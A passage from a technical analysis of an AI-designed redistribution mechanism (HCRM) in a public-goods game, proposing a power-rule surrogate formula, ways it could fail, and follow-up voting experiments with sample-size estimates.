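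The formula should be fitted on some groups and tested on others. Its error should also be compared with that of the liberal egalitarian rule, because the two give the same payouts in some rounds. When all four players give the same fraction of their endowments, the formula pays each of them a quarter of the fund, whatever the value of *b*. If many rounds are like this, even a bad surrogate will have a low average error. It would help to report separately how well the formula predicts payouts to people who gave less than half of their endowments.

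A slight extension would test whether HCRM really pays by relative contribution. Give endowments their own power *a*:

log(*yᵢ*/*yⱼ*) = *b* × log(*cᵢ*/*cⱼ*) − *a* × log(*eᵢ*/*eⱼ*).

Only relative contributions count if *a* equals *b*, and only absolute contributions count if *a* is zero. A value in between would mean HCRM only partly corrects for unequal endowments. Pairs of tail players can't help estimate *a* because their endowments are equal, but every round with unequal endowments includes up to three usable pairs of a head player and a tail player.

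### Where the power rule could fail

The power rule's clearest weakness is its treatment of players who give nothing. They receive nothing if anyone else contributes, whereas HCRM always gives every player a positive share. Adding a constant to every relative contribution would fix this, but the constant would have to be about 0.2 at *b* = 2 to match the 6.1 per cent of the fund that HCMD-zero paid to a head player who gave nothing. Every player would then get credit for a fifth of their endowment before giving anything, which would weaken the penalty for low giving that the formula is supposed to capture.

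The power rule also has no fixed standard of generosity, because it depends only on the ratios between contributions. Four equally endowed players receive the same shares when they give 2, 2, 2 and 4 coins as when they give 5, 5, 5 and 10. If HCRM has a real threshold near half the endowment, no value of *b* can fit both rounds. A better surrogate might then replace the power with the flat-then-rising shape that Balaguer and colleagues see in HCMD-zero.

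The power rule could also fail because of other players' choices. Under the rule, the ratio between two players' payouts depends only on what those two gave. HCRM's network passes information between all four players before it sets their scores, so HCRM's ratio might change when a third player gives less. One could check this by comparing rounds in which two players' contributions stayed the same but the other players' contributions changed.

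Finally, *b* might vary with the endowment condition, or HCRM might treat head players more harshly or leniently than tail players who give the same fraction. Fitting *b* separately for each condition would show whether it varies, though the fit would be least reliable in (10, 2, 2, 2), where tail players who contribute can give only half or all of their coins. A surrogate that needed a different *b* for every condition and another adjustment for head players might predict payouts well, but it would not explain much.

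### Votes that would test each ingredient

If the power rule passed these checks, new groups could vote on it. Their results would be comparable with the 2022 experiments only if players learned each rule from its payouts, without a description.

The missing vote between the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules would test the role of relative contributions, preferably with endowments of (10, 2, 2, 2) and (10, 4, 4, 4). A vote between relative and absolute versions of the power rule would probably be less informative, because the absolute version becomes extreme. At *b* = 3, the head player in (10, 4, 4, 4) would take 84 per cent of the fund if everyone gave everything. Tail players would presumably reject that, and their votes would provide little evidence about milder rules.

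To test the penalty on low giving, players in groups with equal endowments should vote between the fitted power rule and the liberal egalitarian rule. HCRM won 63.3 per cent of votes against the same payouts, and the power rule should do about as well if it captures whatever people liked about HCRM. To have a good chance of detecting such a lead, the experiment would need between about 110 and 440 players, depending on how strongly votes within a group are correlated. A further vote between the power rule and a rule with a real threshold could show whether people care where the penalty begins.

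A direct contest between the surrogate and HCRM would test whether the two produce the same results. This would require the trained network and also a larger sample, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. Showing that the surrogate's vote share is within 5 points of a tie would require roughly 400 to 1,600 players. Researchers without the network could instead repeat HCRM's contests against the three hand-written rules, replacing HCRM with the surrogate, and compare contributions, earnings and votes with the published data.
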